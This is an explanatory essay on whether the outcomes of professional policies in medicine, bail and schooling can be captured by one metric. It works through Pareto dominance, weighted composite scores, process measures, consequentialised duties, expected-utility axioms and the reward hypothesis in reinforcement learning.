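# Can the outcomes of professional decisions be measured by one metric, or do they need several?

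## What is a professional policy, and what does an outcome metric measure?

Outcome measurement means judging professional work by what happens to the people it affects. Hospitals count deaths after surgery, school systems compare test scores, and courts record how many defendants miss a hearing after a judge releases them. Regulators and funders use these figures to compare professionals. Software developers use them to train programs that advise or replace professionals, and to check whether the programs do any better.

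Nearly all such work has more than one result that matters. A treatment can lengthen a patient's life but leave the patient unable to live alone. A strict bail judge may prevent some crimes but also cause innocent people to lose their jobs. Anyone who wants to rank hospitals, or set a single target for a program, has to decide whether one number can represent all of these results. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) recounts that Aristotle suggested some values differ too much to be measured in one unit, such as money, though he also hinted that money might be adequate for practical purposes.

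### Good decisions and good results

People find it hard to keep in mind that a good decision can end badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Each student read two versions, placed well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions and the students had been told to rate the quality of the thinking. The sample was small, but the survey for *Twin-2K-500* (2025),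 with over 2,000 respondents, found the same pattern on a similar scale, with averages of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death.

The same problem arises when language models make the decisions. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, wanted to assess how well they choose when triaging insurance claims, but rejected realized outcomes as a measure because they depend on chance as well as on the quality of the choice. Helzner accepts outcomes as a direct measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. The paper instead proposes testing whether the choices are consistent with one another, which removes the effect of luck because it doesn't use results. But a doctor whose choices are perfectly consistent can still be wrong about which drug works.

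Repetition offers another way out. Baron and Hershey grant that outcomes can teach us about probabilities, though only across a run of similar decisions. If the true risk of death is 8%, one death is nearly uninformative. A thousand such operations should bring about 80 deaths, and chance alone would keep the total between roughly 63 and 97 in about 95 runs out of 100. A hospital with 160 deaths has not simply been unlucky. (It might have sicker patients, though, and repetition does nothing to correct for that.)

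So the sensible thing to evaluate is a policy. A *professional policy* is a rule or settled practice that fixes what a professional does in each kind of case. One example is to operate when the artery is narrower than a certain width, and another is to have pupils who fail the reading test repeat the year. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses data on bail judges in New York City to study several policies. One is to release every defendant, and another is to have the other 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%.

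A policy produces a range of results across the cases it covers, and researchers usually summarise them by their average. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) gives one definition of when a policy beats another that uses only average results. An average leaves out how much the results vary. Two surgical policies may save the same number of patients in a typical decade while one of them has an occasional disastrous year, and a hospital could reasonably care about the difference. The same paper also describes a method for comparing whole distributions, which keeps that information.

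### Metrics, proxies and weights

An *outcome* is a result of a policy for the people it affects, such as whether a patient lives or a child learns to read. An *outcome metric* is a number, such as survivors per 1,000 patients, that measures how well a policy's results turned out, in one respect or overall. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, distinguishes outcome measures from process measures, which track the steps staff should follow to provide good care. According to its *Types of Measures Overview*, an outcome measure concerns the patient's health or a change in it. A clinic that gives every eligible patient the recommended drug has a perfect process score whether or not anyone lives longer, though CMS does ask for a scientific basis for believing that the process makes a good outcome more likely.

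The outcome that matters is often hard to record, so people measure a *proxy*, something related that is easier to record. A multiple-choice test, for example, is a proxy for being able to read. Bail research relies heavily on proxies. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial in four Utah counties, in which judges saw a computed risk score for some defendants and not for others. The trial measures new crime by arrests or citations for offences that can lead to incarceration, so it misses unsolved burglaries and includes mistaken arrests. It measures failure to appear by the warrants that courts issue after defendants miss a required date.

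A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing or be newly arrested, as the two Utah metrics define those events. The New York study likewise sets misconduct to zero for everyone a judge detains. A judge who jailed everybody until trial would therefore have a perfect record on these metrics. They leave out the harm that jail does to someone who would have come back to court anyway, so that harm needs a separate measure.

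People often combine two or more outcome metrics into a single number, called a *composite score*. For example, a school rating might combine test results with attendance. The usual method is to multiply each metric by a *weight* and add the products. A weight is an exchange rate that sets how much one unit of an outcome counts against a unit of another. If survival has a weight of 2 and independent living a weight of 1, one extra survivor makes up for two fewer patients who live on their own. A weight depends on the units used, so it doesn't show how important an outcome is in general, although people often read it that way. If a school records attendance in five-day weeks instead of days, the weight on attendance has to be five times as large to leave the rating unchanged.

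The Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool in the Utah trial, involves a similar step from several numbers to one verdict. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another from 1 to 6 for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. These are forecasts, whereas an outcome metric describes what has already happened. The scoring is the same everywhere, but Imai and colleagues explain that each jurisdiction has its own framework, based partly on local circumstances and values, for turning the results into one recommendation to the judge. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same defendant with the same scores and flag.

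### Four policies for one clinic

An imaginary clinic treats seriously ill patients and is choosing among four policies. Each entry below is the number of additional patients per 1,000, compared with current practice, who survive, who live independently, or whose stated wishes the staff follow.

| Policy | Survive | Live independently | Stated wishes followed | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
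| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 |

One patient can count in more than one column, so the sums are scores, not numbers of people. Policy B adds 60 patients who live independently but only 20 who survive, which is possible if most of the 60 would also have survived under current practice, but in a nursing home.

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It makes sense to check for dominated policies before arguing about how to weight the metrics. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) illustrates dominance with a buyer who wants a cheap, fast car. A BMW at 50,000 euros with a top speed of 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln at 60,000 euros that reaches 130. It does not dominate an old VW Beetle, which is much slower but costs 3,000.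 The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no available option dominates. If a 100,000-euro Ferrari that reaches 232 km/h is also on offer, the frontier consists of the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari, and the buyer can rule out the Lincoln. But the frontier depends on what the buyer measures. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln is back on the frontier.

None of the clinic's four policies is dominated by another, so all four are on the frontier. Policy A has the most survivors, B the most patients living independently and C the most patients whose wishes the staff follow, so no other policy can dominate any of them. Policy D isn't the best on any of these measures, but it beats A on wishes, B on survival and C on independence, by 35 to 20 each time. A fifth policy with results of 30 on survival, 30 on independence and 20 on wishes would be dominated by A, which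 is better on the first two and equal on the third.

Equal weights put D last but leave A, B and C tied at 120, so they don't settle the matter either. Choosing them is also a value judgement, because it counts one more survivor as exactly equal to one more patient whose wishes the staff follow, which many people would dispute. If the clinic doubles the weight on survival, A leads with 180, followed by C with 160 and B and D with 140 each. If it doubles the weight on independence instead, B leads, and if it doubles the weight on wishes, C leads.

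### Kinds, units and rankings

A table like this raises three separate questions: whether the outcomes differ in kind, whether they share a unit, and whether there is an overall ranking of the policies. Someone who concludes from the table that the policies are too different to rank is treating these as one question.

Two outcomes differ in kind when neither is a form of the other and they are not both forms of some third good, or, in Chang's terms, when they do not reduce in either way. A painting's beauty, for instance, would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful consisted only in pleasing its viewers. A patient can survive an operation that he or she had refused, so survival and respect for a patient's wishes are clearly separate outcomes.

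*Incommensurable outcomes* have no common unit in which both can be measured, but they may still be comparable. The word comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans noticed that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is clearly longer. Every column in the clinic's table counts patients per 1,000, which is a common unit of headcount but not of value. With a common unit of value, the clinic could also measure how much good one more survivor represents compared with one more patient who lives at home. Health economists try to do roughly this for length and quality of life with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY.

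A ranking can exist without any such unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who may find oatmeal clearly better than cereal but be unable to say how much better. Chang warns against inferring from the lack of a unit that options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better overall, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison of their overall value holds. This mistake is easy to make because different fields use the word differently. Emmerich and Deutz call two options incomparable whenever neither dominates the other. A and B are incomparable in this sense only because each is better on some metric, and a clinic could still have excellent reasons to prefer one of them.

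People often make ordinary purchases that involve several objectives without working out an exact trade-off between them. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (2020) observe in *Even Swaps* that a traveller who wants only the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco has an easy decision, but that having a single objective is "a rare luxury". Suppose a traveller cares about both fare and time, and can fly nonstop in six hours for $320 or change planes and take eleven hours for $300. Neither ticket is better on both measures, but most people would readily choose the nonstop flight. They need to know only that an hour is worth more than $4 to them, not exactly what it is worth. If the slower flight cost $150, the threshold would rise to $34 an hour, and more travellers would have to think about the choice.

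The same reasoning lets the clinic rank more of its policies than the tie at 120 suggests. Suppose its ethics committee cannot agree on weights, but agrees that one more survivor counts for more than one more patient living independently, which counts for more than one more patient whose wishes the staff follow. If each extra patient within a column counts the same, this ordering is enough to put A first, because A's gains outweigh its losses against every other policy. Compared with B, A gains 40 survivors and gives up 20 patients living independently and 20 whose wishes the staff follow. Compared with C, it gains 20 survivors and 20 patients living independently, and gives up 40 whose wishes the staff follow. Compared with D, it gains 25 survivors and 5 patients living independently, and gives up 15 whose wishes the staff follow. The ordering does not settle the choice between B and C,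 for which the members would have to say how far apart the weights are. Philosophers dispute whether some pairs of options would stay unranked however long the members talked.

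## Do outcomes cover everything that makes a professional decision good?

The first two columns of the clinic's table record things that happen to patients, surviving and living at home, while the third records something the staff do, which is following a patient's wishes. If the way professionals treat people matters in itself, a clinic could record every effect on its patients' health and still miss part of what makes its decisions good.

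### Results and practices

In 2017 Richard Susskind, a British adviser on legal technology, told two thousand neurosurgeons that what patients really want is health, not neurosurgeons. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (2018), he applies the same reasoning to every profession. He argues that clients want the results professionals bring, so if another method reliably delivers those results more cheaply or better, there is no reason to keep the old way of working. He suspects that if scientists developed an affordable vaccine against all cancers, we would not restrict it to keep oncologists in work.

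The new method need not resemble the old one. In an online court, the parties send their evidence and arguments to a human judge electronically, and the judge sends back a binding decision. No machine can deliver a barrister's closing speech, but an online court doesn't need closing speeches. Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue similarly in *The Future of the Professions* that people ask for professional judgement because they are uncertain, so the question is whether a machine could handle the uncertainty better. One of their examples is a Stanford system that classified photographs of skin lesions as accurately as leading dermatologists, using patterns from 129,450 past cases.

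Yet the same article raises the question of whether society should let machines pass life sentences or turn off life support, even if they are able to. If only outcomes mattered, the answer would depend only on whether the machines' decisions had better outcomes. Susskind concedes that some practices might be worth keeping for their own sake, though he struggles to think of any. Hearing both sides may be one, since he says litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality". A judge who refuses to listen to one side can still reach a final and even correct decision, but has not resolved the dispute fairly.

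Flood (2018), in *Are professions merely a set of outcomes*, calls Susskind's position extreme instrumentalism because it treats professionals as problem solvers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale develops a fuller objection in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. He argues that medicine and teaching value certain practices as "constitutive of the field", meaning that the practices are part of the work itself and not just a means to a goal. He imagines a school that locks students in a room with a computer program each day until they have mastered it. He says the school should not prefer this method even if its students get better test results than those taught by ordinary lessons. Good teachers inspire and encourage students instead of using force, and so show them how to discuss and deliberate as citizens.

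Part of this answer is about results, so Susskind could agree that the locked room produces poor citizens and ask for a measure of citizenship alongside the test scores. But the objection to force would remain even if the students became excellent citizens.

Pasquale also points out that professionals often have to help clients work out their goals. A patient with advanced heart failure might have to choose between open-heart surgery, with a 10% chance of living eleven more months, and likely death within three months. Two patients with identical prospects could reasonably choose differently, so nobody can say which result is better for a patient without learning what that patient values. Perhaps software could help patients work that out too, but it would then be doing more than delivering a result specified in advance. Pasquale still sees a place for metrics, but he wants professionals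 to help design the ones that authorities use to judge them.

### Process as evidence of results

Someone who cares only about results still has reason to look at process, because results can be poor evidence of how well a professional works. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of a 1966 paper, describes three approaches to judging care, based on structure, process or outcome. *Structure* is the setting, meaning the facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Donabedian separates process from outcome much as CMS does, but he counts how competently staff work as part of process, as well as which steps they follow.

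Donabedian calls outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care but lists several problems with them. Many things besides care affect a patient's health, some results take decades to appear, and a bad result doesn't show where the care went wrong. A result that usually counts as a success can also be wrong for a particular patient. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in a set position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle. Donabedian also cites a study in which 24 administrative officials produced 80 criteria for judging patient care between them. The researchers thought a single comprehensive criterion would probably never exist.

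In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) calculated how much chance variation in deaths can obscure differences in hospital care. They imagined two hospitals that each admit 450 heart-attack patients a year, with the same mix of patients. Trials had shown that four treatments, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, reduce deaths. Mant and Hicks estimated that 30% of patients would die if a hospital used none of the four, and 14% if it used them all whenever appropriate. Suppose one hospital uses none and the other uses them just enough to reduce deaths to 25%. To detect the difference reliably from deaths, an inspector would need 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of records. An inspector who checked which treatments patients received would need only 27 from each. If the second hospital's death rate were 29%, comparing deaths would take 73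 years of records, and comparing treatments would take four months.

The calculation covers only treatments with proven effects. Death rates also reflect things a checklist of drugs leaves out, such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. Mant and Hicks accept that deaths become a more useful measure if those things matter a great deal. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) also concludes that process measures are more sensitive to differences in quality, while outcomes are of greater interest in themselves.

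This does little to support Pasquale's objection. Aspirin counts as good care in the calculation because trials showed that it saves lives, and if better trials showed that it didn't, hospitals would have no reason to record it. His objection holds only if some practices would be worth keeping even if they didn't save lives.

### Counting a breach of duty as a bad outcome

Professional duties are the obvious example of something outcomes might not cover. Judges should give both sides a fair hearing, and doctors should keep patients' secrets, get consent before operating and be candid about their mistakes. Patients' survival figures don't show whether their doctors fulfilled these duties.

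Philosophers can account for such duties in terms of outcomes by *consequentialising* them, which means counting a breach of a duty as a bad feature of the outcome and then judging acts by how their outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that this works because philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, and so the act itself. The clinic does something similar with its column for wishes followed.

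Suppose two doctors are each about to give a journalist a patient's diagnosis. Their colleague Dr Lee can stop them both, but only by giving the journalist the diagnosis of a third patient, one of her own. If the clinic only counts breaches of confidence, Lee should disclose the diagnosis, because one breach is better than two. The common view is that she should not, because she owes her patient confidentiality whatever her colleagues do.

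The ranking supports that verdict only if it depends on who is choosing. Lee must rank one breach of her own as worse than two by her colleagues, though a bystander would rank the two as worse. The usual justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Emet argues in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that anyone who bases duties on outcomes has to accept values that vary from person to person in this way.

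A weight can express the difference. If Lee counts her own breach as *w* times as bad as a colleague's, talking costs *w* and silence costs 2, so she should stay silent when *w* is greater than 2. But if talking would prevent ten breaches, *w* has to be greater than 10. No finite weight can represent a duty that holds however many breaches Lee could prevent. Some philosophers accept a limit and allow a breach when it prevents enough harm. (Software designers face a similar choice between penalising a forbidden act and ruling it out.)

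The ranking may have to depend on time as well. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, compares four rules against promise-breaking and notes that the same four exist for any duty of this kind. The four rules give Lee the same answer when her colleagues would commit the other breaches, but not when she would commit all the breaches herself.

| Rule | One breach by Lee or two by colleagues | One or two by Lee, all today | One by Lee today or two by Lee next week |
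|---|---|---|---|
| Never breach a confidence | Stay silent | Wrong either way | Wrong either way |
| Never breach a confidence if able to keep them all | Stay silent | No verdict | No verdict |
| Commit as few breaches as possible over time | Stay silent | Commit one | Commit one today |
| Commit as few breaches as possible at each moment | Stay silent | Commit one | Commit none today |

Hammerton rejects the first two rules because they don't determine what Lee should do when she cannot keep every confidence. The remaining two require her to minimise something, as an outcome metric would, but only one allows her to betray one patient today to avoid betraying two next week. If she may not do this, an outcome has to rank differently for her today than it will next week.

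These additions make the duty harder to measure. With a total count of breaches, everyone at the clinic has the same number to reduce. If the ranking depends on the person, ten doctors need ten rankings, and if it also depends on the time, each ranking can change from day to day. A regulator could still record each doctor's own breaches, but if it told every doctor to minimise the combined total, it would be telling Lee to betray a patient. A manager can more safely use the total to choose between two training courses, since neither course requires anyone to do that.

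Breaches are also hard to observe. A patient may never find out that a doctor broke confidentiality, and a signed consent form doesn't prove that the patient understood the operation. To record breaches, an assessor would have to examine how the staff behaved, which means assessing process again.

Some philosophers call the method a gimmick. One way to apply it is to take any moral theory and rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This reproduces the theory's verdicts, but somebody has to work those out first, so a clinic can't use the resulting score to find out what its duties are. Defenders reply that they start from independent judgements about what each person ought to prefer. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) objects that such rankings can give everyone more reason to prefer a world where they all act wrongly to one where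 they all act rightly.

A further difficulty arises if there are situations in which every option is wrong, as Hammerton's first rule implies. A ranking with a top place can't allow for such situations, because it makes at least one option permissible. One proposed solution is to rank three outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each is outranked by another. No single score can produce this ranking, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must also be higher than C's.

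### Do people value fair treatment apart from the result?

Susskind's case rests on what clients want, so it matters whether they want fair treatment as well as a good result. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues studied this kind of fairness, called *procedural justice*, at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia, in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*. They randomly assigned 60 police operations to normal practice or a new script. A normal stop lasted about 20 seconds and consisted mostly of instructions for blowing into the device. The script, which included information about road deaths, was meant to convey respect, neutrality and good motives and to give drivers a chance to speak. The researchers received survey answers from 1,107 drivers who had the scripted stop and 1,655 who had the normal one.

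According to Police Now's *Procedural justice insight briefing* (2020), drivers in the scripted group were 1.2 times as likely to say their views on drink-driving had changed, and they were slightly more satisfied with the police. They also trusted the officer more, but felt no greater obligation to obey the police. Operations were randomly assigned to use the script, so breath-test results should have been similar in the two groups and are unlikely to explain the difference in satisfaction. The change in views on drink-driving is weaker evidence, because facts about road deaths could change someone's mind however the officer behaved.

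The satisfaction result may not hold elsewhere. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* reports a Scottish trial designed to replicate the Queensland one, with drivers whom police stopped in December 2013 and January 2014. The Scottish trial did not reproduce the improvement in satisfaction.

Susskind could accept the Queensland finding and add satisfaction to the list of results that clients want. But satisfaction is only a proxy for fair treatment. A judge who has already decided a case can satisfy a defendant by pretending to listen, and a defendant who gets a fair hearing and loses may still be dissatisfied.

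## When can one number represent several outcomes?

Even if the clinic finds a good measure for everything it cares about, including how its staff treat people, it still has several numbers for each policy. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known account of when a single number can replace them. Their theory concerns choices with uncertain results, which suits professional policies, since nobody knows in advance exactly how many patients a policy will save.

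### Four axioms and a theorem

In this theory a *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The bypass operation in Baron and Hershey's study was a lottery with a 92% chance of relief and an 8% chance of death. Write L ≽ M if L is at least as good as M, and L ≈ M if they are equally good. The expression *p*L + (1 − *p*)N stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability *p* and to N otherwise. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, set out the four axioms in roughly this form:

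| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | L ≽ M exactly when (1 − *p*)L + *p*N ≽ (1 − *p*)M + *p*N, for any *p* between 0 and 1 |
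| Continuity | If M ranks between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≈ M for some *p* |

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets drug N or the doctor's choice of drug L or M. The doctor's choice matters only if the toss rules out N, so the doctor may as well assume that it does and pick whichever of L and M is better.

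Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its *utility*, such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Anyone who ranks lotteries this way also satisfies the axioms.

The proof constructs the utilities from the person's own preferences. For example, a defendant who can accept a plea bargain or go to trial might prefer acquittal to the bargain and the bargain to conviction. We can set the utility of acquittal at 1 and the utility of conviction at 0. If the defendant finds the bargain exactly as good as a trial with a 70% chance of acquittal, the bargain has a utility of 0.7. A lawyer who puts the chance of acquittal at 60% should then recommend the bargain.

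The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Utilities of 10 for conviction, 80 for the bargain and 110 for acquittal would lead to the same advice. Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility has meaning only through the preferences it represents, so two sets of numbers that represent the same preferences mean the same thing.

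The theorem shows that the number exists, but not what it is. A defendant who has no idea how the bargain compares with a trial can't work it out from the axioms, and the clinic's ethics committee can't use them to work out how much a survivor counts relative to a patient who lives at home. But if the committee can answer a few such questions, its answers to many others follow from the theorem.

### Adding up the metrics

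The theorem assigns a utility to each combination of results, such as the 60, 40 and 20 of policy A. It does not require this utility to be a weighted sum of the three. The weighted sum has the form

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a policy's results on survival, independence and wishes, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) explains that adding scores across metrics requires an extra condition, *additive independence*. It holds if preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of the results on each metric separately, not on which results occur together. For example, the results of two programmes might depend on a coin toss. The first adds 60 survivors and 60 patients living independently on heads, and 20 of each on tails. The second adds 60 survivors and 20 patients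 living independently on heads, and 20 survivors and 60 patients living independently on tails. Both offer an even chance of 60 or 20 on each metric, so they are equally good under additive independence. A committee that especially wants to avoid poor results on both metrics at once would prefer the second programme, and no sum of separate scores for the metrics can represent that preference.

The formula above also assumes that each extra patient within a column counts the same, so 40 extra survivors for certain must be exactly as good as an equal chance of 20 or 60 extra survivors.

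If both conditions hold, the committee can find its weights by comparing a certain result with a gamble. The certain result is 60 on survival and 20 on the other two metrics. The gamble has probability *p* of giving 60 on all three metrics and otherwise gives 20 on all three. The committee adjusts *p* until it is indifferent between them. The certain result has a utility of 20 + 40w₁ and the gamble has a utility of 20 + 40*p*, so the weight on survival equals *p*. Two similar comparisons give the other weights. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, policy A scores 46, C 38, B 36 and D 35. If the three answers add up to 1.3 instead of 1, either the committee has made a mistake or the weighted sum doesn't fit its preferences.

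Members who dislike gambles can consider trade-offs instead. They might ask how many more patients would have to live independently to make up for ten fewer survivors. If the answer is 20, survival has twice the weight of independence.

The committee often needs only approximate weights. The difference in utility between A and B is 40w₁ − 20w₂ − 20w₃, which equals 60w₁ − 20 because the weights add up to 1. So A beats B exactly when the weight on survival is greater than 1/3. Likewise, B beats C when the weight on independence is greater than 1/3, and C beats A when the weight on wishes is greater than 1/3. A member who gives survival a weight of 0.4 and one who gives it 0.9 can therefore agree that A is better than B.

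Policy D scores 35 under any weights. The scores of A, B and C always average 40, so at least one of them always beats D, although none dominates it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point to this in *Scalar reward is not enough* as a general limit of linear weighting, since some options on the Pareto frontier cannot come first under any weights. Single numbers that aren't weighted sums can avoid this limit. If the clinic scored each policy by its lowest column value, D would win with 35 against 20 for each of the others.

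In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum in a different way. He assumed that each member of a society has preferences that satisfy the four axioms, that the society's ranking satisfies them too, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus an arbitrary constant.

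The same mathematics works with metrics in place of people. The last assumption then becomes that two policies with the same expected result on every metric are equally good overall. The committee that fears a year in which everything goes badly would reject this, because it prefers one of the two coin-toss programmes even though their expected results are the same. A committee that accepts the assumption has to use a weighted sum of the metrics.

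Harsanyi's theorem still does not determine the weights. A committee that gives survival a weight of 0.2 satisfies his assumptions just as well as one that gives it 0.8. Even positive weights are guaranteed only if we also assume that doing better on one metric and no worse on the others is an improvement. The proof derives the weights from the overall ranking, so it doesn't help someone who needs the weights to find that ranking.

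### Giving up an axiom

A committee might not satisfy all four axioms, and what can then represent its preferences depends on which axiom fails.

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, but a set of utility functions can. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, traces this idea from Robert Aumann's 1962 work to later work by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a utility. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the two are unranked.

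The clinic's committee was in this position when it agreed only that survival counts for more than independence, and independence for more than wishes. Many weightings fit that agreement, but all are mixtures of the three in this table, so checking those three is enough.

| Weights on survival, independence and wishes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
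| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |

Policy A still comes first, since it ties only under equal weights, which the committee has ruled out. The ranking of the other three policies depends on the weights. C beats B in the first row but loses to it in the second, while D beats B in the first row and beats C in the second. If the members agreed only that more is better on each metric, Aryal's analysis would allow every set of non-negative weights, and a policy would beat another only by dominating it.

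The committee could still pick one weighting from the set and use it to calculate a composite score. The score would be consistent with everything the members had agreed on, but it would also rank B, C and D, even though the members had not.

Continuity fails if the committee puts survival strictly first and uses independence only to break ties. It then prefers 21 survivors with nobody extra living independently to 20 survivors with 60 living independently, and prefers that to 20 survivors with nobody extra living independently. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of a 21st survivor raises the expected number of survivors above 20 and makes the gamble better than the middle outcome, and with no such chance the gamble is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good.

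In the 1950s the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what follows from the other three axioms alone. Each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single utility. A *lexicographic ordering* ranks these lists the way a dictionary orders words, using the second entry only if the first entries are equal. If survival is the first entry, the clinic's policies rank A, C, D, B.

A very large weight on survival gives the same rankings as the strict ordering as long as the results are certain. If survival had 10,000 times the weight of independence, one more survivor would outweigh any possible difference in independence, because the table counts patients per 1,000. The rankings can differ once chance is involved. With these weights, a one-in-a-million chance of another survivor is worth less than one more patient living at home, while the strict ordering ranks that chance above 500 more patients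 living at home. Few doctors would accept the strict ordering's ranking, so continuity looks like a reasonable assumption for this clinic, even if some professional duties work like the strict ordering.

The independence axiom can fail when a clinic sets a minimum for an average. Suppose the clinic wants as many patients as possible to live independently, provided that it can expect at least 30 extra survivors. It then prefers policy A to policy B, which adds only 20. But suppose the clinic's funder will toss a coin and impose policy C on heads, leaving the clinic's choice to take effect only on tails. If the clinic chooses A, it can expect 50 extra survivors and 30 more patients living independently. If it chooses B, it can expect 30 and 40. Both choices now meet the minimum, so the clinic prefers B, although the coin has nothing to do with how A compares with B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*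 (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example for programs that learn under constraints.

People also violate independence when they care about certainty. The economist Maurice Allais described an example in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. Some people see this pattern of choices as a mistake, while others think it is reasonable to give up a chance of more money for certainty. If it is reasonable, maximising an expected number is the wrong model of what these people want.

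### Can every goal be a single reward?

These axioms also matter in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries out actions, receives a *scalar reward* (a single number) after each step, and learns to make the total as large as possible. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. If Sutton is right, the designers of an automated clinic should be able to express everything they want from it in one number.

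Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of things the program observes and does. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, every history has a utility. But that isn't yet a reward in the usual sense, because the amount each step adds could depend on everything that happened before it. The program, or whoever sends the reward, might need to remember the whole history to calculate that amount.

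To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two histories and put the same event *t* at the start of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the event. The utility of *t* followed by a history *h* is then

u(*t*, *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*)u(*h*)

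where r(*t*) is the reward for the event. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms.

A simple teaching goal violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a tutoring program should give each pupil one mathematics lesson and one reading lesson, in either order. Reading is the better second lesson only if the first was mathematics, but a reward that depends only on the current lesson must favour the same second lesson whichever came first. The designer can solve this by making the reward also depend on a record of the first lesson, so the problem is a lack of memory rather than a conflict of values. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar puzzle from earlier research to the same axiom.

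Bowling and colleagues also discuss conflicting values, using the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They argue that a list of rewards can represent more goals than a single reward can, but that each of the additional goals violates at least one axiom. Many people doubt that one number can capture the taxi's balance, but anyone who thinks it needs several rewards should therefore be able to identify the axiom that its goal violates.

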